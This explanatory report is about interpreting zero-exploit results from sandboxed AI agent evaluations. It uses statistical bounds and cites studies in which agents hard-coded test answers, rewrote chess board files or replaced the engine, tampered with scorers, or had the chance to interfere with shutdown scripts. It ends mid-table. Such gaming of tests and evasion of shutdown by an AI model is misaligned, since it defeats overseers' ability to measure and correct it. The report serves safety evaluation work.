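# Interpreting null results when sandboxed AI agents do not exploit available loopholes

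## What a null result is and the ways it can arise

AI safety researchers often test agents by putting them in a sandbox and giving them a task with a loophole, which lets an agent appear to complete the task without doing the work. They then count how often the agent exploits the loophole without being told to look for one. The result is null if they record no exploits even though a loophole was available. Developers cite null results as signs that a system is safe to release, but whether they are right to do so depends on what else could have produced those results.

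An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, combined with a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information and turns its output into actions such as editing a file or running a command. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare model's answers about what it would do are poor evidence of what an agent built on it will do, because the agent works from far messier information and can act on it. This is a reason to observe agents directly, which testers do in a sandbox, a closed test system meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems. In this report, an environment is one task setting with its instructions, tools, scoring rule and loophole. A run is one attempt by an agent at one environment, from start to finish.

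A loophole is a way to score well on a task, or to satisfy the letter of a rule, while defeating its purpose. An exploit is an agent's use of a loophole. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gives a simple example. A model has the goal of keeping as many gold rings as it can, but it must comply with a user who asks for "some" of them. It can do so by handing over one.

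The people who write a test decide its purpose. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes this view in a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations. It counts an unintended solution as cheating whether or not the instructions forbade it, and whether or not the model understood that the testers would object, because the resulting score does not measure the skill the testers cared about. Agents also have more opportunities to cheat than chatbots, since a tool that runs arbitrary code allows solutions that nobody planned for. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Such behaviour is usually called "reward hacking", a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

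### A test file and a graduation rate

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, the agent worked in a directory containing the problem statement, a solution template, a list of test cases with their correct answers, and a script that ran the solution on those cases. The agent could read, edit and run all four files. It could write a program that solved the problem, but it could also rewrite the script so that everything passed, change the expected answers, or submit a "solution" that just looked the answers up. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changes to whatever judges correctness, including the tests and the expected outputs.

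In this study, neither OpenAI's Codex nor Anthropic's Claude Code, both running 2025 models, altered or deleted a test file on any of the 145 problems with sound tests. If the researchers had counted only this behaviour, they would have had a null result for both agents. But they also looked for hard-coded answers, and found one case from Codex and three from Claude Code on the same problems. A null result therefore applies only to the behaviour the researchers counted, and the agent may still have exploited a different loophole in the same tasks.

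The other kind of loophole involves no tampering at all. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built simulated regulations, and one of their examples is a regional school system that rewards schools for their graduation rates. A school can raise its rate by persuading its weakest students to leave. It breaks no rule, and the reported rate climbs although no student has learned anything more. (The models in that study wrote such plans after reinforcement learning on the simulated score; they did not run a school system step by step.)

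A scorer can tell whether an agent overwrote a test by comparing the files from before and after the run. But in the school case every step is permissible, so the scorer has to know the rule's purpose and judge whether the plan defeats it.

### Cannot, tends not to, will not

People use null results to support three easily confused claims: that the agent cannot exploit this kind of loophole, that it tends not to, and that it will not do so in deployment (real use outside the test).

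Saying that an agent cannot exploit a loophole is a claim about capability. On Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's rough definition, an agent is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried. A test that counts unprompted exploits gives the agent no particular reason to try, so finding none is weak evidence that it cannot. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes a stronger argument about whether any method of elicitation (prompting, tools, extra training, a longer search) could bring the behaviour out. If the behaviour is rare in ordinary testing, capable and incapable models will both show none of it almost every time, and a larger test of the same sort barely helps. One reproduced exploit, however, is nearly conclusive evidence that the behaviour can be elicited.

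"Tends not to" is a claim about propensity, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Tidler, Prunty and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's tendency to exhibit particular behaviours. Propensity is what the test measures most directly, so a null result can support this claim for the environments and instructions that the testers used. Evidence about capability cannot replace the test, because *PropensityBench* (2025), which put agents under operational pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to behave safely. A very capable agent may leave alone a loophole that a less capable one would try to exploit.

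Concluding that an agent will not exploit loopholes in deployment requires a reason to think that the test resembles the situations the agent will meet, and the test cannot supply that reason by itself. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the harm occurs in one kind of situation, which the test almost never includes and deployment almost always does. The test then comes out clean however many runs it contains, and the harm rate in deployment can be close to one. Real cases will be milder, but the same reasoning applies. A clean record on short programming problems puts no bound on the harm rate when an agent handles a school's enrolment figures, unless someone argues separately that behaviour carries over.

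### The chain behind a recorded exploit

For an exploit to appear in the testers' count, five things have to happen in a row. The loophole works. The agent notices it, chooses to use it and carries the exploit out. Then the scorer catches it. ("Notices" and "chooses" are shorthand for what the agent does, and imply nothing about an inner life.)

Loopholes fail to work more often than one might expect, because testers rarely try them all. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an example in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports. Before scoring, SWE-bench restores the test files on its list to their original state. An agent that overwrote one of them would gain nothing, and a tester counting successful overwrites would get zero whatever the agent did. The benchmark does not reset every other file that an agent creates, which leaves a loophole that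 does work.

Whether an agent notices a loophole depends on the layout of the task as well as on the agent. In a directory of four files, the test script is hard to miss. In a large codebase or a long regulation, an agent may finish the task without reading the part that contains the loophole.

Whether an agent uses a loophole it has noticed may depend on how well it can score through honest work. Nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Google's Gemini CLI hard-coded answers in two of those nine problems and in none of the 145 sound ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the absence of hard-coding on the other 145 was clearly not a fixed trait of the agent. An agent may also hold back only because it suspects a test (evaluation awareness).

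An agent can attempt an exploit and fail to carry it out. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated financial market that keeps separate records of an agent's stated reasoning, the action it attempted, what the market's rules allowed, and the evidence available to a monitor. Their trading agents submitted rule-breaking orders that the simulation rejected. Readers need to know whether a study counts attempts or only completed violations, because these orders would be left out of the second count. Unless a study says otherwise, a failed attempt does not count as an exploit.

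A null result can also arise because the scorer misses an exploit. In Luo and colleagues' market, monitors became worse at detecting manipulation once the researchers removed names that gave away each actor's role, and a score that penalises both misses and false alarms fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. *SpecBench* (2026) measures exploitation in coding tasks as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. This works well for detecting an agent that has memorised the visible tests, but less well for detecting a shortcut that happens to pass both sets. A scorer who inspects only the successful runs will also miss exploits that failed. At least two of Claude Code's three hard-coded solutions did not pass even the visible tests.

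Invented probabilities show how the links combine. Each figure below assumes that the links above it have held.

| Link | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The loophole works | 0.9 | 90% |
| The agent notices it | 0.5 | 45% |
| The agent chooses to use it | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| The agent carries out the exploit | 0.9 | 4.05% |
| The scorer catches it | 2/3 | 2.7% |

The exploit rate, the probability that a run contains an exploit, is about 4% here. The testers would record 2.7%, because their detection sensitivity (the share of real exploits that the scoring method catches) is only two thirds. If any of the five numbers were zero, the recorded rate would be zero. Two of the five, whether the loophole works and whether the scorer catches its use, are properties of the test rather than the agent.

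Very different agents can also produce the same recorded rate. The agent in the table notices loopholes half the time and uses one in ten of those it notices. Another agent might notice them in only 5% of cases but use all of those it notices. Since 0.05 × 1 equals 0.5 × 0.1, the testers would again record 2.7%, and a short test of either agent could easily come out at zero. If both agents get better at noticing loopholes, the first agent's recorded rate can at most double, to 5.4%, while the second's rises to 27% by the time it notices half of them. To predict how the next version of an agent will behave, testers therefore need to know which link produced the zero, and they can't learn that from the count alone.

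### When a zero counts as evidence

An agent is unsafe, in the sense used here, if it exploits loopholes more often than the testers can tolerate. A null result is evidence that an agent is acceptable only to the extent that an unsafe agent would have been less likely to produce it. If an unsafe agent would almost certainly have produced a recorded exploit and an acceptable one probably would not, a null result is strong evidence that the tested agent is acceptable. If both would usually produce no recorded exploits, the result is only weak evidence either way. The likelihood ratio quantifies this comparison. Kaur developed the argument for prompts meant to draw harmful answers out of a model, but it also applies to loopholes because it depends only on how often a test catches each kind of system.

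A test's value depends on the difference between the rates at which safe and unsafe agents exploit its loopholes, so a harsher test is not automatically better. If a test provokes exploits from nearly every agent, it does not distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones, and passing it is weak evidence that an agent is safe. To estimate how an unsafe agent would have done, testers can run a positive control, an agent known to exploit loopholes, through the same test and check whether the test detects it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report their scores.

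If a test would usually have caught an unsafe agent, a null result is evidence that the agent is safe, and sometimes good evidence. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong as a general rule. Kaur makes this argument against critics who treat safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, and draws a comparison with medicine. Early drug approvals took the absence of adverse events in small trials as a sign of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. The remedy was to run trials large enough to support the claims people wanted to make, rather than to dismiss trials as uninformative.

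A null result does not prove that an agent is safe. The loophole may not have worked, the agent may have overlooked it, or the scorer may have missed its use. Even if none of these problems occurred, an agent that rarely exploits loopholes can, by chance, exploit none in a finite number of runs.

In a hypothetical test, testers build 10 environments, each with its own instructions, tools, scoring rule and loophole. They run one agent 20 times in each environment, for a total of 200 runs, and never tell it to look for loopholes. They record no exploits.

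## What zero exploits in a given number of runs can rule out

Two hundred runs without an exploit are consistent with an exploit rate of zero or one in a thousand, and would not be very surprising even if the rate were one in two hundred. Simple arithmetic gives the highest rate that could plausibly produce this result, provided that the loopholes work, the scorer catches every exploit and the runs are independent. Full independence is unlikely because runs from the same environment tend to turn out alike, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 unrelated runs.

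### The upper bound

If a run contains an exploit with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For 200 runs this comes to 82% when p is 0.1%, 37% when p is 0.5%, 13% when p is 1%, and less than 2% when p is 2%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

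With 200 runs, p is 1.49%.

Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the upper bound on p is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" known to doctors in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of their examples, about radiologists' contrast dyes, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new dye covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye, so the report cannot show that the new dye is as safe as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged the same rule on surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their operations, in *Probability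 of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They restricted it to series of more than 30 patients because the approximation is poor for small n.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Exploits expected in 100,000 similar runs at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.81% | 10.34% | about 9,810 |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% | about 1,490 |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | about 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1000% | 0.1002% | about 100 |

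If no exploits occur, it takes at least 29 runs to bring the one-sided 95% upper bound on the exploit rate below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs.

The exact formula is the zero-count case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and works for any count. If testers record k exploits, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time. In 200 runs, one exploit instead of none raises the bound from 1.49% to 2.35%. The two-sided version reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit, and Kaur gives both formulas. For 200 clean runs, the two-sided upper limit is 1.83%, so "95% confidence" alone does not specify which bound was calculated.

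### What the 95% refers to

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that 95% confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. This is different from a 95% probability that the agent's exploit rate is below 1.49%, because the calculation started from a rate and produced the probability of a clean test. Suppose a developer tests twenty agents, each with a true rate of 1.5%. About one of them should show no exploits, and for that agent the 1.49% bound will be wrong.

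The rule of three puts an upper bound on the exploit rate but does not estimate it. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule gives decision makers a worst case and no sense of the likely figure. They propose 2/(5n) as a point estimate after zero events, derived by minimising the largest expected error. For 200 runs that is 0.2%, compared with a bound of 1.5%. They also warn that combining several such bounds in one calculation compounds the pessimism.

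The table's upper bound of 1,490 exploits applies only to 100,000 similar runs, meaning runs with the same agent, the same mix of environments and the same instructions.

### Bayesian bounds

To assign probabilities to the exploit rate itself, testers have to state what they believed before the test. Bayesian methods express that belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and update it with the data to get a posterior. The usual prior for yes-or-no outcomes is a beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior amounts to having already seen *a* exploits in *a* + *b* runs, and after 200 runs without an exploit it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + 200).

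When the count is zero, the data add nothing to a, the parameter that counts exploits, so its value in the posterior comes entirely from the prior. The choice of prior therefore matters far more than it would after a few dozen exploits. The table applies four priors to the same 200 runs without exploits.

| Prior | Mean exploit rate after the test | 95% probability that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
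| Uniform, Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 0.50% | 1.48% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5): a common default with more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1): still more weight at the extremes | 0.05% | 0.29% |
| Beta(4, 96): as if a similar agent had exploited loopholes 4 times in 100 runs | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Statisticians use both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior when they want to assume as little as possible, but the two give different bounds. The uniform prior nearly reproduces the classical bound, while the Jeffreys prior cuts it by a third. Winkler and colleagues show that shrinking a in a Beta(a, a) prior can push the bound as close to zero as one likes. They add that all these symmetric priors assign a 50% chance that the rate is above one half, which hardly anyone believes about a rare side effect.

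The two priors also give different predictions. If the testers repeated all 200 runs, the chance of again seeing no exploits would be 50% under the uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior. The difference matters little for 100,000 similar runs, where the probability of at least one exploit is 99.8% under the uniform prior and about 96% under the Jeffreys prior.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should use what they already know. For the new dye, they take the old dye's risk of 0.15% as the prior mean and assume a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Both calculations use the same data, so anyone who doubts that the new dye resembles the old one has no reason to accept the lower figure. The same applies to a limit that a developer calculates by assuming that a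 new agent behaves like its well-tested predecessor.

They also show that a high bound is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the posterior mean. A tester could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm. If they use the upper bound as its false-alarm rate, they will underestimate how serious the first real alarm is.

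### How far a clean test should shift belief

Kaur works with two candidate rates, one unsafe and one acceptable, and asks how much better the acceptable rate explains a clean test. The likelihood ratio is

[(1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

and multiplying the earlier odds that the agent is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. In the running example, an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5% give a ratio of 0.37. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of "unsafe" at 27%. If the rates in question are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.90, and the probability falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Two hundred runs are simply too few to distinguish agents that rarely exploit loopholes from agents that do so half as often.

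Kaur's sample sizes assume an acceptable rate of half the unsafe one, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The number of runs needed depends heavily on this assumption. With an unsafe rate of 1%, a tenfold shift in the odds takes 230 clean runs if an acceptable agent never exploits loopholes, 458 if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, and 2,281 if it is 0.9%. A claim that a clean test "shifts belief tenfold" therefore means little until the testers name both rates, and setting the acceptable rate to zero makes the same result look like stronger evidence.

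Showing that one system is better than another takes even more data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

Every budget runs out somewhere. If N is the largest number of runs anyone can afford, r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the unsafe one, and τ is the likelihood ratio that the testers need to reach, then a clean test can reach τ only when the unsafe rate is above roughly

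−ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

If the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one and the result only has to halve the odds, the limit for 100,000 runs is about 0.0014%, or one exploit in 72,000 runs. For a team that can do only 200 runs, it is about 0.7%. Kaur presents this as an impossibility theorem. It does follow from its assumptions, but these are narrower than the name suggests, since they include a fixed scoring rule and independent trials. If testers adopt a stricter rule, such as one that also counts failed attempts, they measure a more frequent event, whose rate may be above the limit.

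A more searching test can also overcome this limit. Suppose that a procedure draws an exploit out of 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no exploit when applied once, the likelihood ratio is one ninth. A passive test for a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that. Kaur adds a condition that testers could easily overlook, which is that the whole campaign counts as one trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has completed only one trial.

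Whether a single exploit is stronger evidence about an agent's exploit rate than a clean test depends on how common exploits are. For 200 runs and an acceptable rate of half the unsafe one, Kaur's formula shows the two results are equally strong evidence at an unsafe rate of about 0.35%. Below that rate, the single exploit is stronger evidence. When the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%, one exploit in 200 runs is 1.81 times as likely from the unsafe agent as from the acceptable one, while a clean test is 0.90 times as likely. Above 0.35%, the clean test is stronger evidence. At 1% against 0.5%, the ratio for one exploit is 0.73, which slightly favours the acceptable agent, because the unsafe agent would be expected to produce two exploits in 200 runs and the acceptable agent one.

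The likelihood ratio needed to justify release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on the odds, before the test, that the agent is unsafe. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe agent divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one, and let O be those odds. Release minimises the expected loss when the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O). With even odds, the ratio of 0.37 from the running example justifies release only if a wrong release is at most about 2.7 times as bad as a needless delay. If the testers had good reason to start at one chance in ten that the agent was unsafe, the same test would justify release for L up to about 25. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a wrong release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs 915 clean runs at an unsafe rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

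This gives a release decision a clear basis, but L and O are judgements that cannot be derived from any number of runs. The comparison also covers only the two rates that the testers chose.

### When the tolerable rate is tiny

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, recall that their work began with requirements that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could establish such figures by itself. Other evidence, such as good engineering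 practice, can support a stronger reliability claim, but they did not think it could support one this strong.

Most loopholes do not need such a strict standard. A developer may well tolerate a coding agent that hard-codes a test answer once in ten thousand tasks. The result applies when a single exploit could do severe damage, or when an agent will run so often that even a tiny rate produces many exploits.

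Zhao and colleagues offer a partial reply called conservative Bayesian inference. They argue that an engineer who has to supply a complete prior will pick a convenient distribution, which adds assumptions that nobody can defend. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result. They ask the engineer only for a limited statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand." Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

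Take the 200 clean runs, and suppose that the testers were 80% confident beforehand that the exploit rate was at most 0.1%. They want to claim that it is at most 1%. The worst prior that fits puts the 80% exactly at 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%, where it undermines the claim but remains as compatible as possible with a clean test. The probability that the claim is true is then

0.8 × 0.999^200 / (0.8 × 0.999^200 + 0.2 × 0.99^200)

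or 96%. On this reckoning 173 clean runs are enough for 95%, while the classical bound needs 299. With a prior confidence of only 50%, however, the testers would need 326 runs, more than the classical method requires. A demanding target gains little from the method. If the testers were 80% confident of a rate at or below 0.01% and wanted to claim 0.1%, 200 clean runs would lift their confidence only to 83%. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

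The 80% also needs a justification. For cars, Zhao and colleagues look for one in simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify these by conventional means but can't verify the learned driving software that way. Access controls or file resets that block an exploit are the counterpart for an agent. An 80% figure for the model's own tendency to exploit loopholes is much harder to justify. The basic method also assumes a constant failure rate, which an update to the agent can change.

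### Getting more from each run

A count of exploits doesn't show how close a clean run came to containing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to recover this information. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be small but positive even for a query the model nearly always refuses. They put the probabilities on a doubly logarithmic scale, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line relating each value to the share of queries that exceed it. They then extend the line to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set.

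They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the data. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases closest to a null result, where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the likelier one.

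The forecast depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data and on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Fitting the line also requires probabilities above zero. In the running example, all ten environments have an observed rate of 0 out of 20, so the testers cannot fit a line. They would have to run each environment many more times, or calculate the probability of an exploit directly from the model's outputs, which is difficult when an exploit takes many steps.

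Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then sample from the altered model and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is a thousand times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. By the rule of three, ruling out a probability that small would take about 30,000 ordinary samples with no harmful answers.

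Angell and colleagues also found that one harmless reply is weak evidence that a model will not give a harmful reply to the same request. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most probable answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Wording also mattered. For one request to another small model, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was zero, but for a paraphrase of that request it was 14%. A tight bound for one environment may therefore not hold for a reworded version of the same task. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they applied it only to single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Agents work over many steps, and Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to such cases but have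 not tested the extension.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours without using the model's weights. Their method keeps the prompts that produced the most severe outputs, generates variations on them, then repeats the process with a higher threshold each time. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the estimated probability of reaching the highest threshold is one in a thousand. They applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. In those two models they measured excessively long output, which varies by degree. An exploit usually either happens or does not, so testers would first need a score for how close a run came to one. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say that their figures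 do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

All three methods produce estimates, which can be too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible replies form a branching tree. The paper's algorithm searches the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Because the search can only have missed some, the true probability is at least this total. This holds even if the search was poor, as long as the judge that labels replies as harmful is right and a reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows.

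The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues therefore gives a lower bound, but interpreting a null result requires an upper bound. For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, ordinary sampling on a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply and gave an upper limit of 26% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability was at least two in a hundred trillion. The search can thus show that a harmful reply is possible, although a rate that small would make no practical difference, but it can't show that the rate is low enough. It also requires the model's token probabilities, and each result covers a single fixed prompt. For an agent whose developers release neither weights nor token probabilities, the upper bound still comes from counting runs.

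## Experiments that push the agent harder

The 1.49% bound from 200 clean runs applies to one agent under one set of instructions. The same agent might leave a loophole alone after a mild request, yet use it after a demand for the highest possible score or a long string of failures. Testers can check this by repeating the test with stronger wording, more time, a wider search or extra training, and seeing whether the number of exploits stays at zero.

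### An unbeatable chess engine

Some of the early experiments of this kind used chess. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told agents to win as Black against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. The agents played by typing commands and could access the files that ran the game, so they could win by rewriting the position on the board or by replacing Stockfish. Palisade recorded such hacks in 88% of runs by OpenAI's o3 and in none by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

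A replication later that year kept Palisade's scaffold, gave each agent 20 steps, and varied the end of the prompt. A language model classified the runs, counting attempted hacks as hacks and putting runs in which the agent only planned or hinted at a hack in a separate group.

| Model | Hacked, ordinary prompt | Hacked, "win at all costs" | Only planned or hinted, "win at all costs" |
|---|---|---|---|
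| o3 | 72% | 76% | 22% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 16% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the hack rate did not distinguish Claude 3.7 from Claude Opus 4. With one sentence added to the prompt, Claude 3.7 hacked a few times and Opus 4 never did, so Opus 4's zero is the better evidence of restraint. This evidence is imperfect because Opus 4 considered a hack in 27% of the runs with the added sentence, though the judge set a low bar for that label. One run received it because the model listed "looking for configuration files" among its options, and the model then only looked around.

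The researchers also reran Opus 4 under the stronger prompt with 37 and 100 steps, and still saw no hack. This makes it less likely that the model had run out of time. The extra steps do little to lower the upper bound on the hacking rate, because a game with 100 steps is still one run. If no hacks occur, the bound is 14% after 20 games, 5.8% after 50 and 3.0% after 100. The number of games also affects the comparison with Claude 3.7. An agent that hacks in 4% of games has a 44% chance of not hacking in any of 20 games, and a 1.7% chance over 100.

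In one of the replication's three other scenarios, agents factorising numbers on a machine that was about to shut down could interfere with the shutdown script. Each of the three Claude models left the script alone in all five runs for every combination of prompt and layout. Five clean runs are weak evidence, because the upper bound on the rate of interference for any one combination is still 45%.

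Another scenario used tasks from METR's research-engineering benchmark, cut down so that the model gave its plan and code in a single reply. On a task about shortening a training script, o3 proposed a hack in 98% of runs. On a second task, about speeding up a low-level program, preliminary runs with the ordinary prompt produced no hacks. Asking for the best score "at all costs" raised the rate to 16%, and telling the model that it could modify the scoring file raised it to 92%. METR had seen hacks in about 20% of runs on the full version of this task, without any such prompt. The single-reply version probably produced none under the ordinary prompt because it was too short, whereas METR's agents could try honest work first and turn to cheating when their score stopped improving.

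### Pressure over many rounds

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for long enough that they could run out of honest ways to improve. It gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks, each in a directory that contained the correct answers to a public evaluation set. After each of up to 30 rounds, a user message reported the agent's score on that set and asked for a higher one. An agent could raise the score by copying the answers or training on them, but neither would help on a second, hidden set. Each agent attempted each task three times, and 403 of the 1,326 runs contained an exploit.

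The exploits tended to come late. Among runs with an exploit, the median first exploit came in round 7 for OpenAI's GPT models and round 10 for Anthropic's Claude models. If the researchers had stopped after five rounds, they would have recorded more than half of those runs as exploit-free.

The researchers also varied the tone of the user's messages, running each of four agents once on each of three tasks, for 12 runs per tone. By round five, 3 of the 12 runs contained an exploit when the user was friendly ("Nice improvement"), 9 when the user was insistent ("This still is not enough!!!"), and 5 when the user swore at the agent. Twelve runs per tone are too few to be sure that the drop from 9 to 5 is real, but testers should not assume that harsher messages produce more exploits.

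One agent, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had no recorded exploits in 102 runs despite the insistent messages. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 2.9% on its exploit rate, which is somewhat too low because the runs cover only 34 tasks. The scoring may also have missed a few exploits, since the judge overlooked 15 and raised 2 false alarms on a sample that people also labelled. A more serious problem is that the zero may reflect Llama's limited ability, which makes it poor grounds for trusting a stronger successor. Llama is an old and comparatively weak model, and agents that did better on the hidden sets also exploited more often (a rank correlation of 0.72 after all 30 rounds). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) likewise found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially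 raises their exploit rates.

### Searching for loopholes in 72 rule systems

In both experiments, the exploit was easy to find once an agent looked. But when a loophole lies in the wording of a long regulation, a null result may mean only that the search was too weak. Liu and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of schools and graduation rates, measured this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Their main method works as follows.

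1. A language model reads a regulation, its own role, a list of what earns and loses points, and any patches added so far. It has to score well, and nobody mentions loopholes.
2. It writes six plans in ordinary prose.
3. A second model acts as a simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences, and calculates a score. The first model sees neither the list nor the rules that link actions to consequences.
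4. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns more the higher it ranks among the six, and more again if it beats the best score so far. Reinforcement learning then makes plans like the rewarded ones more likely.
5. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch that closes it and adds the patch to the text for the next round.

Ten rounds of six make 60 plans for each rule system.

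Thirty-two of the systems are historical. Liu and colleagues took real regulations that regulators had later amended to close loopholes, removed the amendments, and kept them as an answer key. The key for the airline ticket system has ten amendments, some of which deal with "hidden-city" tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through their real destination, then skips the last leg. Another 20 systems are synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 retell the synthetic ones in fictional worlds.

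The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, giving each the same budget. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

| Search method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling: all plans at once, no patches fed back | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting: patches fed back after each round | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
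| Evolutionary search: good plans combined and altered | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

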